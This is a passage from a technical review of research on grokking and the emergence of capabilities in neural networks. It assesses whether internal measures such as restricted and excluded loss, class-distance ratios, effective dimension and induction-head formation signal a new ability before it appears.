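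To compute excluded loss, the researchers deleted only the key frequencies and measured the network's loss on the training pairs. A memorised solution should involve waves of many frequencies, so deleting a few should hardly affect it. If excluded loss rises, the network has come to depend on the circuit for sums it had previously memorised.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
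|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | begins to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

Excluded loss began to rise at epoch 1,400 and the loss on unseen pairs began to fall at epoch 9,400, a lead of 8,000 epochs, or 0.85 of the emergence time. If emergence means the end of cleanup, the lead is 12,600 epochs, or 0.90. Both leads are measured from the start of the internal change, and they are much shorter when measured from the finished circuit. If circuit formation ends at epoch 9,400, the lead is 4,600 epochs, or 0.33, over the end of cleanup, and zero over the start of the fall in loss on unseen pairs. However, with only the key frequencies left in place, accuracy rose earlier than the network's ordinary accuracy did, so the circuit was useful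 before it was finished.

The start of circuit formation is also a poor guide to when test accuracy will jump. Memorisation was complete by around epoch 1,400 in all five seeds, but the later phases came at different times. Someone who saw excluded loss start to rise could tell that the network would probably generalise, but not whether it would take a few thousand more epochs or many more.

Other internal measures gave less warning. Nanda and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, to track how concentrated the weights were in a few frequencies. Researchers can compute this measure without knowing which frequencies matter. It rose slowly through the first two phases and sharply only during cleanup.

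### Why accuracy waits for cleanup

The logits are the sum of contributions from the addition circuit and from whatever the network has memorised. On a training pair, both raise the right answer's logit relative to the others. On an unseen pair, the circuit still does this, but the memorised part adds more or less arbitrary values, some of them large. The network answers correctly only if the circuit's margin for the right answer exceeds this interference. The loss on unseen pairs depends on the difference between the two, so it can presumably stay flat while both grow.

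Weight decay removes the interference by penalising large weights. Once the circuit fits the training pairs by itself, the weights that store memorised answers add more to the penalty than they take off the training loss. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup. When Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay, the network did not generalise, and excluded loss did not rise either, so the circuit apparently never formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

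The run without weight decay developed neither the circuit nor generalisation. This is consistent with the circuit being necessary for generalisation but can't establish it, because removing weight decay also changes other aspects of training.

The long lead also depends on scarce training data. When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the same kind of network learned the same method but generalised without a long gap after fitting the training pairs. With only 10% or 20%, it did not generalise within 40,000 epochs.

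### Memorising and generalising circuits in competition

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this explanation into a theory that makes predictions. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. On their account, grokking requires three conditions: both a memorising and a generalising circuit can fit the training data, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and training builds it more slowly. Training first builds the memorising circuit, then gradually shifts weight to the generalising one. They tested this account in a toy simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of circuits. The delayed fall in test loss appeared when all three conditions held. When both tables could grow equally fast, the delay vanished, and when the generalising table was less efficient, the test loss never fell.

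Which circuit is cheaper depends on the number of training examples. Each new example is one more thing to memorise, whereas the rule for addition costs the same however many examples there are. So memorising should win on small training sets and the rule on large ones, with a critical size in between where the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, using the same task modulo 113:

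- **Efficiency.** They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data for the rule to supply nearly all of the output. As the training set grew, memorising took larger weights to produce the same logits, and the rule did not.
- **Ungrokking.** They took a network that had already generalised and kept training it on a small part of its data. Below a certain size of training set, accuracy on the other pairs collapsed almost to zero.
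- **No effect of weight decay on the threshold.** The strength of weight decay should cancel out of the comparison between circuits. The collapse did come at the same training-set size for every strength they tried.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, the two circuits might settle into a balance and leave accuracy stuck part of the way up. At least 6 of 200 runs ended like this. The theory allowed for this result but did not require it.

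Ungrokking gives the most direct evidence about what causes the change in accuracy. The researchers only removed training examples, and a network that could add lost the ability. This loss is easy to explain if accuracy depends on the balance between two solutions, but hard to reconcile with the idea that grokking is a one-way discovery of the right rule.

The theory relies on weight decay, but grokking sometimes happens without it, as in the million-step run by Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may also favour efficient solutions, but less strongly than weight decay does. They also don't explain why the generalising circuit develops more slowly, which we would need to know to predict how long the plateau lasts.

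### What an observer could have computed during the run

The main limitation of restricted and excluded loss is that they rely on key frequencies identified in the finished network. Analysing an earlier run would not have supplied them, because a network trained from another seed used different key frequencies (2, 9, 19 and 31).

Two methods avoid this problem. Nanda and colleagues mention a version of excluded loss that deletes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest result, and they report that its curves look broadly similar. Varma and colleagues measured how much of the logits had the form cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) at any frequency, and counted the rest as memorisation. By about step 1,500 of a run they picked at random, the part with this form gave the correct answer a higher logit than the rest did. The test loss began to fall at step 3,500, a lead of about 2,000 steps,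 or 0.57 of the emergence time. They warn that this method overstates the generalising circuit, because the memorising and generalising circuits both favour the right answer on training pairs.

Both versions would give advance warning on a new run of the same task. But they depend on knowing that the solution consists of sines and cosines, which researchers learned by analysing a fully trained network, so neither would help with a task that no network has yet solved.

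It may also be possible to guess early which frequencies a network will use. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained many small networks on modular addition and recorded which frequencies survived. The stronger a frequency was in the random starting weights, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. When they strengthened one frequency well beyond the others before training, it survived nearly every time, which shows that starting strength is a cause of survival.

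A linear classifier given each frequency's starting strength and early rate of change separated the frequencies that survived from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. Ding and colleagues used modulus 59 in some experiments, which gives 29 frequencies, of which three to five typically survive. Predicting that none survive would be right 83% to 90% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless its data contained equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

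He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain part of this mathematically in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, for two-layer networks with small starting weights. All the frequencies within a neuron grow at once, and larger ones grow faster. The frequency that starts out largest, with its input and output waves best aligned, outgrows the others. This predicts which frequencies a network will use, but not when it will generalise.

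### Challenges to the account

In their own grokking experiment, on addition modulo 23, He and colleagues found that memorising and generalising were less clearly separated. During memorisation, the frequencies inside each neuron were already growing, and the solution that fitted the training data was a distorted version of the final one. The weights also kept growing while the test loss fell sharply, whereas in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, they had been shrinking for thousands of epochs by then. Describing the process as two separate circuits may be a simplification that fits some networks better than others.

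In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark emphasise the overall size of the weights. As the weights get larger, training loss falls and then stays low, while test loss falls and then rises. A network whose weights are too large can therefore fit its training data but do badly on new examples until the weights shrink. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues regard this as compatible with their theory and see large starting weights as one reason for slow generalisation.

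Grokking does not require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced it in modular arithmetic with an algorithm that does not use gradient descent. In each round, the algorithm fits the training data exactly, computes which input directions most affect its predictions, and rescales the inputs to emphasise those directions. Training loss was zero in every round, while test loss and accuracy stayed flat for about eight rounds before accuracy climbed quickly to 100%. Throughout the flat period, the matrix of important directions steadily approached a circulant pattern, in which each row repeats the one above it shifted by one place. Such matrices are closely related to sines and cosines, and Mallinar and colleagues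 argue that the algorithm reaches essentially the same solution as the neural networks.

This weakens the idea that weight decay and cleanup explain every hidden build-up before a jump in modular arithmetic, and strengthens the case that the structure itself matters. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix before training, a neural network given 17.5% of the pairs generalised fully within several hundred epochs. Without the transformation, it had not done so after 3,000. Supplying the structure made the ability appear earlier, but the researchers built it into the inputs rather than making it form sooner inside the network. Both of their progress measures also rely on knowledge of the solution, since one assumes the circulant pattern and the other compares each round with the finished model.

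In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that existing measures track regularities produced by weight decay without proving that those regularities are enough for generalisation. They argue that the choice of training pairs matters just as much. Working modulo 97, they kept a square block of the addition table out of the training set and trained on 30% of the remaining pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs peaked at 99% when the block was about 30 numbers wide, but at 57% when it was about 60 wide. The larger block makes up nearly half of the unseen pairs, so if the network got everything outside it right, it solved only about a tenth of the sums inside.

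A clean trigonometric circuit would not fail in the region left out of training, because its formula works for every pair. Either the circuit did not fully form in those networks, or something else kept interfering in that region. The objection is weaker against restricted and excluded loss than against purely descriptive measures, because ablations show that the finished network's answers depend on the key frequencies. But the ablated networks had trained on randomly chosen pairs. Runs with a missing block would be a good test of whether a falling restricted loss predicts full generalisation or only generalisation near the training data.

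Gu and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers. It can be computed without Fourier analysis or a fully trained network. But it moves almost exactly in step with the test loss, so it doesn't change before behaviour does.

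## Changes in representations during grokking, and experiments that alter them

Computing restricted or excluded loss requires first working out how the network adds. Several studies from 2026 try to avoid this requirement by measuring general properties of a network's activations, such as how far apart it places examples with different answers, or how many directions the activations occupy. Such measures could in principle give warning on a task that no network has yet solved. Some studies also alter the representations during training to see whether grokking then comes sooner, later or not at all.

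### Distances between classes

A network that can multiply modulo 97 should give similar activations to all pairs with the same product, and different activations to pairs with different products. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures this with the inter- to intra-class distance ratio:

ILDR = (mean squared distance between class averages) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own class average)

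A class is the set of held-out pairs that share an answer. Golwala computes the ratio every 100 steps from the activations just before the output weights, and raises a flag when it exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala counts the capability as having emerged when accuracy on held-out pairs reaches 95%.

In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the flag came 500 to 1,300 steps before emergence. The average lead was 950 steps, or 19% of the average emergence time. In single runs on other tasks, the lead was 400 steps for addition (9% of emergence time), 2,900 for division (32%) and 14,800 for composing permutations of five objects (73%).

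Accuracy is already rising during much of this lead. In a separate set of five multiplication runs, Golwala recorded accuracy 200 steps after the flag. Chance is about 1%, but accuracy was already 7% in one run, between 31% and 37% in three, and 99% in the fifth. If emergence were defined as accuracy rising above chance, the lead would have been less than 200 steps in all five runs. ILDR also requires the correct answers for the held-out pairs. With those answers, one can also compute the loss on the same pairs, which may well change before accuracy does. Golwala does not compare ILDR with this loss.

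The lead disappeared when the network had more training data. With 40% of the pairs, the flag came 500 steps after emergence, and with 50% it came at the same time. Golwala attributes this to representations and accuracy improving together when data is plentiful. But these two networks reached 95% accuracy at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and a detector that takes its baseline at step 3,000 cannot raise a flag before step 3,100, so the result is at least partly due to the detector's design.

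### Gradual improvement before the jump

Chou and colleagues measure how robustly a network's activations separate the classes. They project the activations onto a random subspace of *N* dimensions and check whether flat boundaries can still separate the classes. The critical dimension is the smallest *N* at which they can with probability at least one half. A lower value means the classes are better untangled, because they stay separable after more information is lost.

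They tracked the critical dimension in multilayer perceptrons (layered networks without attention) and transformers, with three seeds per setting. The tasks were addition modulo 113, permutation composition, and sparse parity with 40 inputs and 3 hidden positions. In every setting, part of the fall in critical dimension came before test accuracy began to rise, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall for training examples and 5% to 50% for unseen ones.

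This counts against a strict version of the "lazy-to-rich" theory, in which a network's features hardly change until grokking begins. The evidence is much stronger in some settings than in others, since a fall of 5% leaves the unseen examples almost as tangled as they were at the start. Chou and colleagues report shares of a total, not lead times, and an observer could not compute those shares during a run because the total is unknown until training ends.

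They also suggest that accuracy lags behind because the output weights learn quickly and, before grokking, their updates favour the training examples over unseen ones. This bias peaked around the time the network had fitted its training set and faded as it generalised. It was much smaller in comparison networks that did not grok.

### Effective dimension and a forced collapse

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, counts the directions that the activations really use. Let μ₁, μ₂ and so on be the variances of the activations along their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions ordered from most variance to least. The effective dimension is

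*D* = (Σμᵢ)² / Σμᵢ².

Ten directions with equal variance give *D* = 10. If one has a variance of 91 and the other nine have 1 each, *D* is 1.2. The calculation uses no labels, so *D* can fall without the activations becoming any better organised by answer.

In Kazanskii's curves for a multilayer perceptron learning addition modulo 97, *D* stays high for most of training and collapses close to the jump in accuracy, most sharply in the deepest layer. These curves suggest that *D* gives little warning, but Kazanskii also dates the collapse to the first step at which *D* in the deepest layer is below half its initial value. In the four of five ordinary runs that grokked, this happened at step 19,100 on average and grokking at step 283,400, a lead of 264,300 steps, or 0.93 of the emergence time.

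Both descriptions can be right if *D* halves early, levels off, and collapses again much later, though Kazanskii does not discuss this. The early halving would still be a poor warning of grokking, because it came at roughly 15,000 to 25,000 steps in every run, while grokking came anywhere from about 250,000 to 500,000. The gap is long partly because Kazanskii counts a run as grokked only when its test accuracy stays above 99.9% for ten evaluations in a row.

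To find out whether compression brings grokking on, Kazanskii added a penalty to the loss equal to the variance outside the *d*\* largest directions:

penalty = Σ μᵢ over all *i* > *d*\*.

The penalty switched on at step 2,000 and reached full strength 333 steps later. *D* fell to half its initial value at about step 2,300, and the networks grokked at about step 6,800. (Elsewhere, the paper reports five-seed averages of 3,700 to 3,900 steps for the halving and 5,900 to 6,900 for grokking.) Ordinary runs took 362,100 steps on average to grok, counting one that never did as 500,000.

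The penalty clearly affects when these networks generalise, but it is less clear that the fall in dimension is responsible. The penalty worked as well when it spared 64 of the 128 directions as when it spared 16, and sparing 8 or fewer made grokking slower and less predictable. The ordinary runs were also a weak baseline, because raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the average time to generalise to 27,200 steps without the penalty.

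The results for transformers give the causal claim less support. At the default width, the best settings only halved the time to grokking on addition. At two larger widths, all ten ordinary transformers grokked, but only three of ten did with a penalty that spared four directions. Pushing a network towards a low dimension is therefore not sufficient for grokking and can prevent it. Kazanskii suggests that the target needs retuning as networks get wider.

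Golwala also changed the training settings when the ILDR flag was triggered. Across three seeds, tripling weight decay brought grokking forward from step 5,567 to step 5,000 on average, and cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed grokking to step 16,267. Weight decay affects grokking anyway, and Golwala did not make the same changes at other times, so the results are weak evidence about ILDR in particular.

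### Supplying the right structure, or the wrong one

A penalty on dimension tells the network nothing about the task. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, ran a more specific test by telling a network which examples to represent alike. The network was a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs. Howe added a second term to its loss:

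total loss = prediction loss + λ × contrastive loss

The contrastive loss is low when examples in the same group have similar activations and examples in different groups do not. If *z*ᵢ is the activation vector for example *i*, projected and scaled to length 1, then each partner *q* from the same group contributes

−log[ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*_q / 0.1) / Σₐ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₐ / 0.1) ],

where the sum runs over all the other examples. Howe could write any grouping into this term while keeping its form and strength the same. One version grouped pairs by their true answer, *a* + *b*. Another grouped them by *a* − *b*, which is wrong for the task but just as regular. A third used random groups of the same sizes.

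The contrastive loss also made the weights two to three times larger, and weight size by itself affects grokking. Howe therefore recorded the overall size of the weights throughout each true-grouping run and forced the weights in an ordinary run with the same seed to match it throughout training. Five further runs used Grokfast, a method that speeds up grokking by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient.

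| Condition | Runs | Generalised within 50,000 epochs | Median epochs to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 | 10 | 19,950 |
| Grokfast | 5 | 5 | 16,150 |
| Grouped by *a* + *b* | 30 | 22 | 24,400 to 33,325, depending on λ |
| Grouped by *a* − *b* | 15 | 14 | 25,200 |
| Random groups | 20 | 0 | none |
| Ordinary training, matched weight size | 15 | 0 | none |

Whether the network generalised depended on which examples were grouped together. Grouping by *a* − *b* probably did no lasting harm because subtraction uses the same sines and cosines as addition, combined differently. A network can fit random groups only by memorising them. Larger weights cannot explain why the true grouping worked, since ordinary training with matched weight sizes failed every time.

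Howe concludes that the grokking delay is the time a network needs to form the right structure. The experiment supports this in part, since it shows that a demand for incompatible structure can block generalisation. But if the delay were simply the wait for the right structure, supplying that structure should shorten it reliably, and it did so only sometimes. The fastest run generalised at epoch 2,000, compared with 5,500 for ordinary training from the same seed, but 8 of the 30 true-grouping runs never generalised, and the median was slower than ordinary training at every strength.

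Howe attributes the stalled runs to the growth in the weights. When Howe kept the weights at a fixed size and used the true grouping, all ten runs generalised, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed. Howe did not test fixed-size weights without the grouping, and cites earlier work in which controlling the size of the weights was enough to change the delay. It is therefore unknown how much of the speed-up comes from the grouping.

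Every 50 epochs in each of the 95 runs in the table, Howe measured how much more similar the activations were within a class than between classes, and what share of the embedding's strength lay in its eight largest frequencies. No run generalised before the similarity gap had exceeded 0.05 or the frequency share had exceeded 0.45, but these thresholds were lenient. Only 51 of the runs generalised, so the other 44 provide no evidence about whether the internal changes came first.

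Howe does not report how often a run crossed those thresholds and then failed to generalise, but at least one did, stalling with a final frequency share of 0.54 and a test accuracy of 28%. Howe does report that every run whose frequency share rose above 0.8 generalised. This would be true even if the share passed 0.8 only during or after the jump in accuracy, so it does not show that the internal change came first.

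### A measure that moves with the test loss

The local learning coefficient, λ (unrelated to Howe's λ), describes the shape of the loss around a network's current weights. Near a minimum, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value is roughly proportional to ε^λ. Halving ε therefore shrinks that volume 32-fold if λ is 5 and about a thousandfold if λ is 10. When λ is low, many nearby settings do almost equally well, which is associated with better generalisation in the underlying theory.

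Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, estimated the coefficient while training two-layer networks, whose neurons square their input, on addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 seeds, the coefficient peaked before the jump in accuracy and fell as the networks generalised. It closely followed the loss on unseen pairs, although the estimate used only training data.

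That makes the coefficient a possible substitute for a test set, but not much of a precursor. If it moves with the test loss, the test loss shares any lead it has over accuracy. Cullen and colleagues say it tracks the onset of generalisation, but give no threshold or lead time. The peak might serve as a warning, but an observer could recognise it only after the coefficient had started to fall. An average over 100 seeds also does not show how clear the peak would be in one run.

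### Why the measured leads differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different layers and different properties. Kazanskii found that the early layers changed little while the deepest layer reorganised, so a study of early layers could miss the reorganisation. Class separation can improve gradually while the number of directions in use stays level. With the critical dimension, an early improvement of any size counts, whereas ILDR has to grow two and a half times before the change counts.

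Even the same quantity can change before or after a capability emerges. Nanda and colleagues saw the weights shrinking throughout circuit formation. Golwala flagged a drop in total weight size only once it fell below 75% of its value at step 3,000. This happened after emergence in all eight multiplication runs, by 450 steps on average, but 12,600 steps before emergence in the permutation run.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, show what a threshold costs in false alarms. Their signal comes from a network's outputs, specifically the log-probabilities that it gives to the right answers on 100 training pairs. They fit a linear model to how these values change over a short window and compute the relative error,

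residual = ‖actual path − fitted path‖ / ‖actual path‖.

A large residual means that training is changing in a way the simple model cannot describe. In modular-addition runs from new seeds, 5 grokked and 12 did not. An alarm set at 5 times a run's baseline caught all five, with a median lead of 1,774 steps over 99% test accuracy, but it also went off in 11 of the 12 runs that did not grok. Requiring two consecutive windows above 10 times the baseline caught four, with a lead of 1,068 steps and six false alarms. The same rule caught none of the grokking runs in another group of seeds. The signal's leads are comparable to ILDR's and it requires no test data, but it is not an internal change.

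The task matters too. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, takes one training step on batch *A* and then one on batch *B*, repeats this from the same weights in the opposite order, and compares the results:

defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η*g*_A‖ · ‖η*g*_B‖),

where θ is the final weights, η the step size and *g* the gradient on each batch. A large defect means that the loss surface has become curved enough for the order to matter. Xu trained transformers to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and to track how deeply brackets are nested. The defect crossed its threshold before 98% test accuracy in all 11 command runs with a detectable rise, and in all 15 bracket runs that grokked.

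For the command task, Xu fitted the lead as 0.149 × *T*^1.18, where *T* is the emergence time. When *T* exceeds about 39,000 steps, the formula gives a lead longer than *T* itself, so it cannot hold for slow training. At the slowest learning rates, the observed leads were 90% to 97% of the emergence time, so the defect rose almost as soon as training began and was little help in predicting when emergence would occur.

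A second measure, the share of weight movement along one direction, fell before grokking on brackets and modular arithmetic but after it on commands. Amplifying the defect sped up grokking by about 32% on commands and 50% on brackets, but had no effect on modular arithmetic. A measure that looks promising on one task therefore needs retesting on other tasks and new seeds. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which makes forecasts for individual grokking runs, reports that its label-free spectral indicator failed when retested.

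### Grokking outside small algorithmic tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks. The handwritten-digit example in *Omnigrok* is a well-known exception, but it may not show hidden progress. Chou and colleagues re-examined it and found that the representations got worse during the plateau. The example used starting weights more than four times their normal size and only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The network ended at about 80% accuracy on a task where a much simpler method reaches nearly 98%. With normal starting weights and all the data, the delay disappeared.

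Grokking is hard to define in language-model pretraining, because the model sees most text only once and has no training set for any particular skill. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) examined ten checkpoints of the language model OLMoE on mathematics, code and two kinds of question answering. It used the loss on training text to decide when the model had memorised something, and focused on test questions that the model eventually answered correctly and consistently. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the study fine-tuned the checkpoints before testing them, so the delays between memorisation and correct answers may not come from pretraining alone.

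Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps. They tested whether each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For each pair, they searched the training text for the phrase containing the contrast, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches". They treated pairs with a match as training examples and the rest as unseen examples.

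On five grammatical phenomena, the 60-million-weight models reached 80% accuracy on matched pairs 100 to 900 steps before they reached it on unmatched pairs, with few exceptions across three seeds. Random splits of the same sizes did not usually produce such long lags. However, the comparison did not control for word frequency, and phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model may learn sooner. The analysis also kept only the 5 of the benchmark's 67 phenomena that showed a clear transition and a significant lag.

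The internal changes in these models accompanied the improvement and did not clearly come before it. Muckatira and colleagues subtracted the activations for the ungrammatical sentence in each pair from those for the grammatical one, and counted how many directions these differences occupied. The number fluctuated during the lag and was higher afterwards, whereas effective dimension fell in Kazanskii's networks. The two results are compatible because the first concerns differences between paired sentences and the second concerns the activations themselves. However, there is no common sign across the two studies to look for in a larger model.

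## Induction heads and the onset of in-context learning

The best-known internal change in language models is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They form early in training, at about the time models become much better at in-context learning, which means using material in the prompt to improve predictions without changing the weights. Because the full circuit and the ability appear so close together, any internal change that comes before the ability must be in the circuit's parts.

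### How the circuit continues a pattern

In the text A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, C is a good prediction for the next token because it followed B earlier. The induction circuit makes this prediction with two attention heads in different layers.

At every position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The head attends strongly from one position to an earlier one if the query at the first matches the key at the second. It then copies the value from the earlier position to the later one. The first head in the circuit, a previous-token head, always attends to the position just before the current one, and so adds the preceding token to each position:

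| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Added by the previous-token head | none | A | B | C | A |

The second head is the induction head. Its keys come from the bottom row and its query comes from the current token. At position 5 the query is B, which matches the key at position 3 because B came just before position 3. The head attends there and copies the token, which raises the probability of C.

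The procedure works for any A, B and C, including sequences that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) use this to identify the heads. They show a model a random sequence of tokens twice and look for heads that attend to the token that followed the current token the first time, and that raise that token's probability. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives to the correct token in this test.

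A standard one-layer transformer cannot form this circuit, because position 3 has to receive information about B before another head can match it. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a version that does not start with a previous-token head. Instead, the first head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head attends to the position after each copy. A search for previous-token heads could miss this version forming.

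### A circuit and an ability that appear together

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 language models, the largest with 40 layers and about 13 billion weights, using one training run for each. They measured in-context learning by how much easier prediction becomes later in a text:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token,

averaged over many texts. The score is negative when context helps, and the size of the gap shows how much. With a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, since *e*^0.4 is 1.49.

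In models with more than one layer, the gap was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. For the large models, this window came 1% to 2% of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

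Predictions of individual tokens changed as expected from the circuit. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The score is a difference between two continuous losses, so the jump does not come from a strict scoring rule. Nor did the jump coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay. But the whole circuit does not measurably precede the ability. In the available checkpoints, the prefix-matching scores rise as the gap between the two losses widens. The large models had only 15 checkpoints each, so a short lead could fall between them.

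There is some reason to expect induction heads to form only shortly before in-context learning improves. In modular addition, a memorised solution interfered with a circuit that already worked, but nothing similar seems to prevent a working induction head from improving predictions. Once the head copies the right tokens, the loss on repeated text falls, and training strengthens the head because it reduces this loss.

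The fact that induction heads form as in-context learning improves also doesn't show that they cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might be learning a general ability to combine heads across layers at this point, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once. Ablations in small attention-only models make this unlikely to be the main explanation, because induction heads supplied almost all of the in-context learning from the start of the window to the end of training. The evidence is weaker for small models with other kinds of layers, and the researchers did not run these ablations on the full-scale models. A constant score after the window may also hide further changes, because the loss at the 50th token keeps falling, and it is probably harder to maintain the same gap from a lower starting point.

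### Supplying the first step

To test the connection by intervention, Olsson and colleagues built part of the circuit into the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position *j* with the key at the position before:

new key at *j* = *s* · *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) · *k*ⱼ₋₁,

where *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With a low *s*, the key at position 3 in the example already represents B, so an induction head can find it without help from another layer.

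One-layer models with smeared keys acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never acquire. In deeper models with smeared keys, it appeared earlier than usual. Barez and colleagues count this as causal evidence about the circuit's formation, because the intervention changes whether and when the circuit can form.

The result suggests that in-context learning is delayed partly because models must first learn to pass on information about previous tokens. It is less specific to induction heads, because smeared keys give that information to every head and would help any other mechanism that needs it. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as weak for large models, where smearing the keys made less difference.

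### Why the loss drops suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened more precisely, on a much smaller problem. Their network saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then saw one of the characters again and had to give its label. Labels were assigned at random from a set of five in each sequence, so the network had to read the answer from the context and could not rely on memorised pairings.

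The network, a two-layer transformer with only attention layers, soon levelled off at 50% accuracy. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the network had already learned to restrict its answer to the two labels in the context. Its accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99%. The researchers measured the strength of each induction head as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. This strength rose as the loss fell, so here too the complete circuit did not clearly form before the network's performance improved.

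To find out what was holding the network back, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They chose one part of the circuit, replaced its activations with those of a perfect version from the first training step, and let the rest of the network learn as usual. A toy model explains the reasoning. Suppose a network must learn three numbers whose product is 1, with the loss

½(1 − *abc*)².

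Gradient descent increases *a* at the rate (1 − *abc*) · *bc*, which is small while *b* and *c* are small. If all three start at 0.1, each doubles after 5 units of time, but their product is still 0.008 and the loss has fallen by about 1.4%. The loss is at 77% of its starting value after 8.1 units, when each number is 0.5, and at 7% after 9.5 units, when each is 0.9. If *b* and *c* are fixed at 1 instead, there is no plateau, and *a* reaches 0.9 after 2.2 units. Similarly, the error in the disjoint-PolyNet, the solvable network for sparse parity, stayed flat because it depended on a product of growing weights.

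In the real network, clamping different parts gave these results:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer's contribution | Matching and copying the label | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
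| Copying the label | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying the label | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| First layer and matching | Copying the label | Smooth exponential fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden drop. One brings information about the previous token forward, the second matches the query to it, and the third copies the label to the output. Copying can determine when the whole circuit forms, although researchers had usually assumed it was easy. With more labels, copying took longer to learn and the whole circuit formed later, while matching took no longer. With more characters, matching took longer instead.

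Perfect attention to the previous token made little difference by itself. This is consistent with the smeared-key result, because a smeared key puts the previous token directly into the key, whereas the clamped head still has to learn to copy the token and a later head has to learn to read it. When the researchers supplied the whole first layer's contribution, the learning curve changed substantially.

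The smooth curves come from clamped training, where each subcircuit develops with the others already in place. In ordinary training, the subcircuits depend on one another and need not develop smoothly. Singh and colleagues checked this by taking checkpoints from an ordinary run, repairing either the previous-token attention or the whole matching operation, and measuring the remaining loss. Both measures still fell suddenly, though the one for copying fell sooner. Clamping therefore explains why the loss drops suddenly, but it does not provide a gradual signal to monitor in an ordinary run.

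This also distinguishes clamping from the progress measures used by Reddy (2023), who tracked internal quantities through training and related them to the sudden onset of in-context learning in a similar labelling task. Singh and colleagues call such measures correlational even when they involve an ablation at each checkpoint, as restricted loss does for modular addition, because the measured quantity may have no influence on how the rest of the network learns. Clamping changes the learning itself, but it takes roughly three times as much computation per iteration as a progress measure, though clamped networks may need fewer iterations. Researchers must also know what a perfect version of each part would do.

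Their ablations also make it harder to say which heads are necessary. Deleting the strongest induction head from the trained network reduced accuracy by only about 1%, because the other seven heads could make up for it. Yet with those seven deleted instead, the strongest head still achieved 98% accuracy. When the researchers trained networks with only one of the eight second-layer heads active, every head could learn the task, but more slowly.

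### The order in which the parts form

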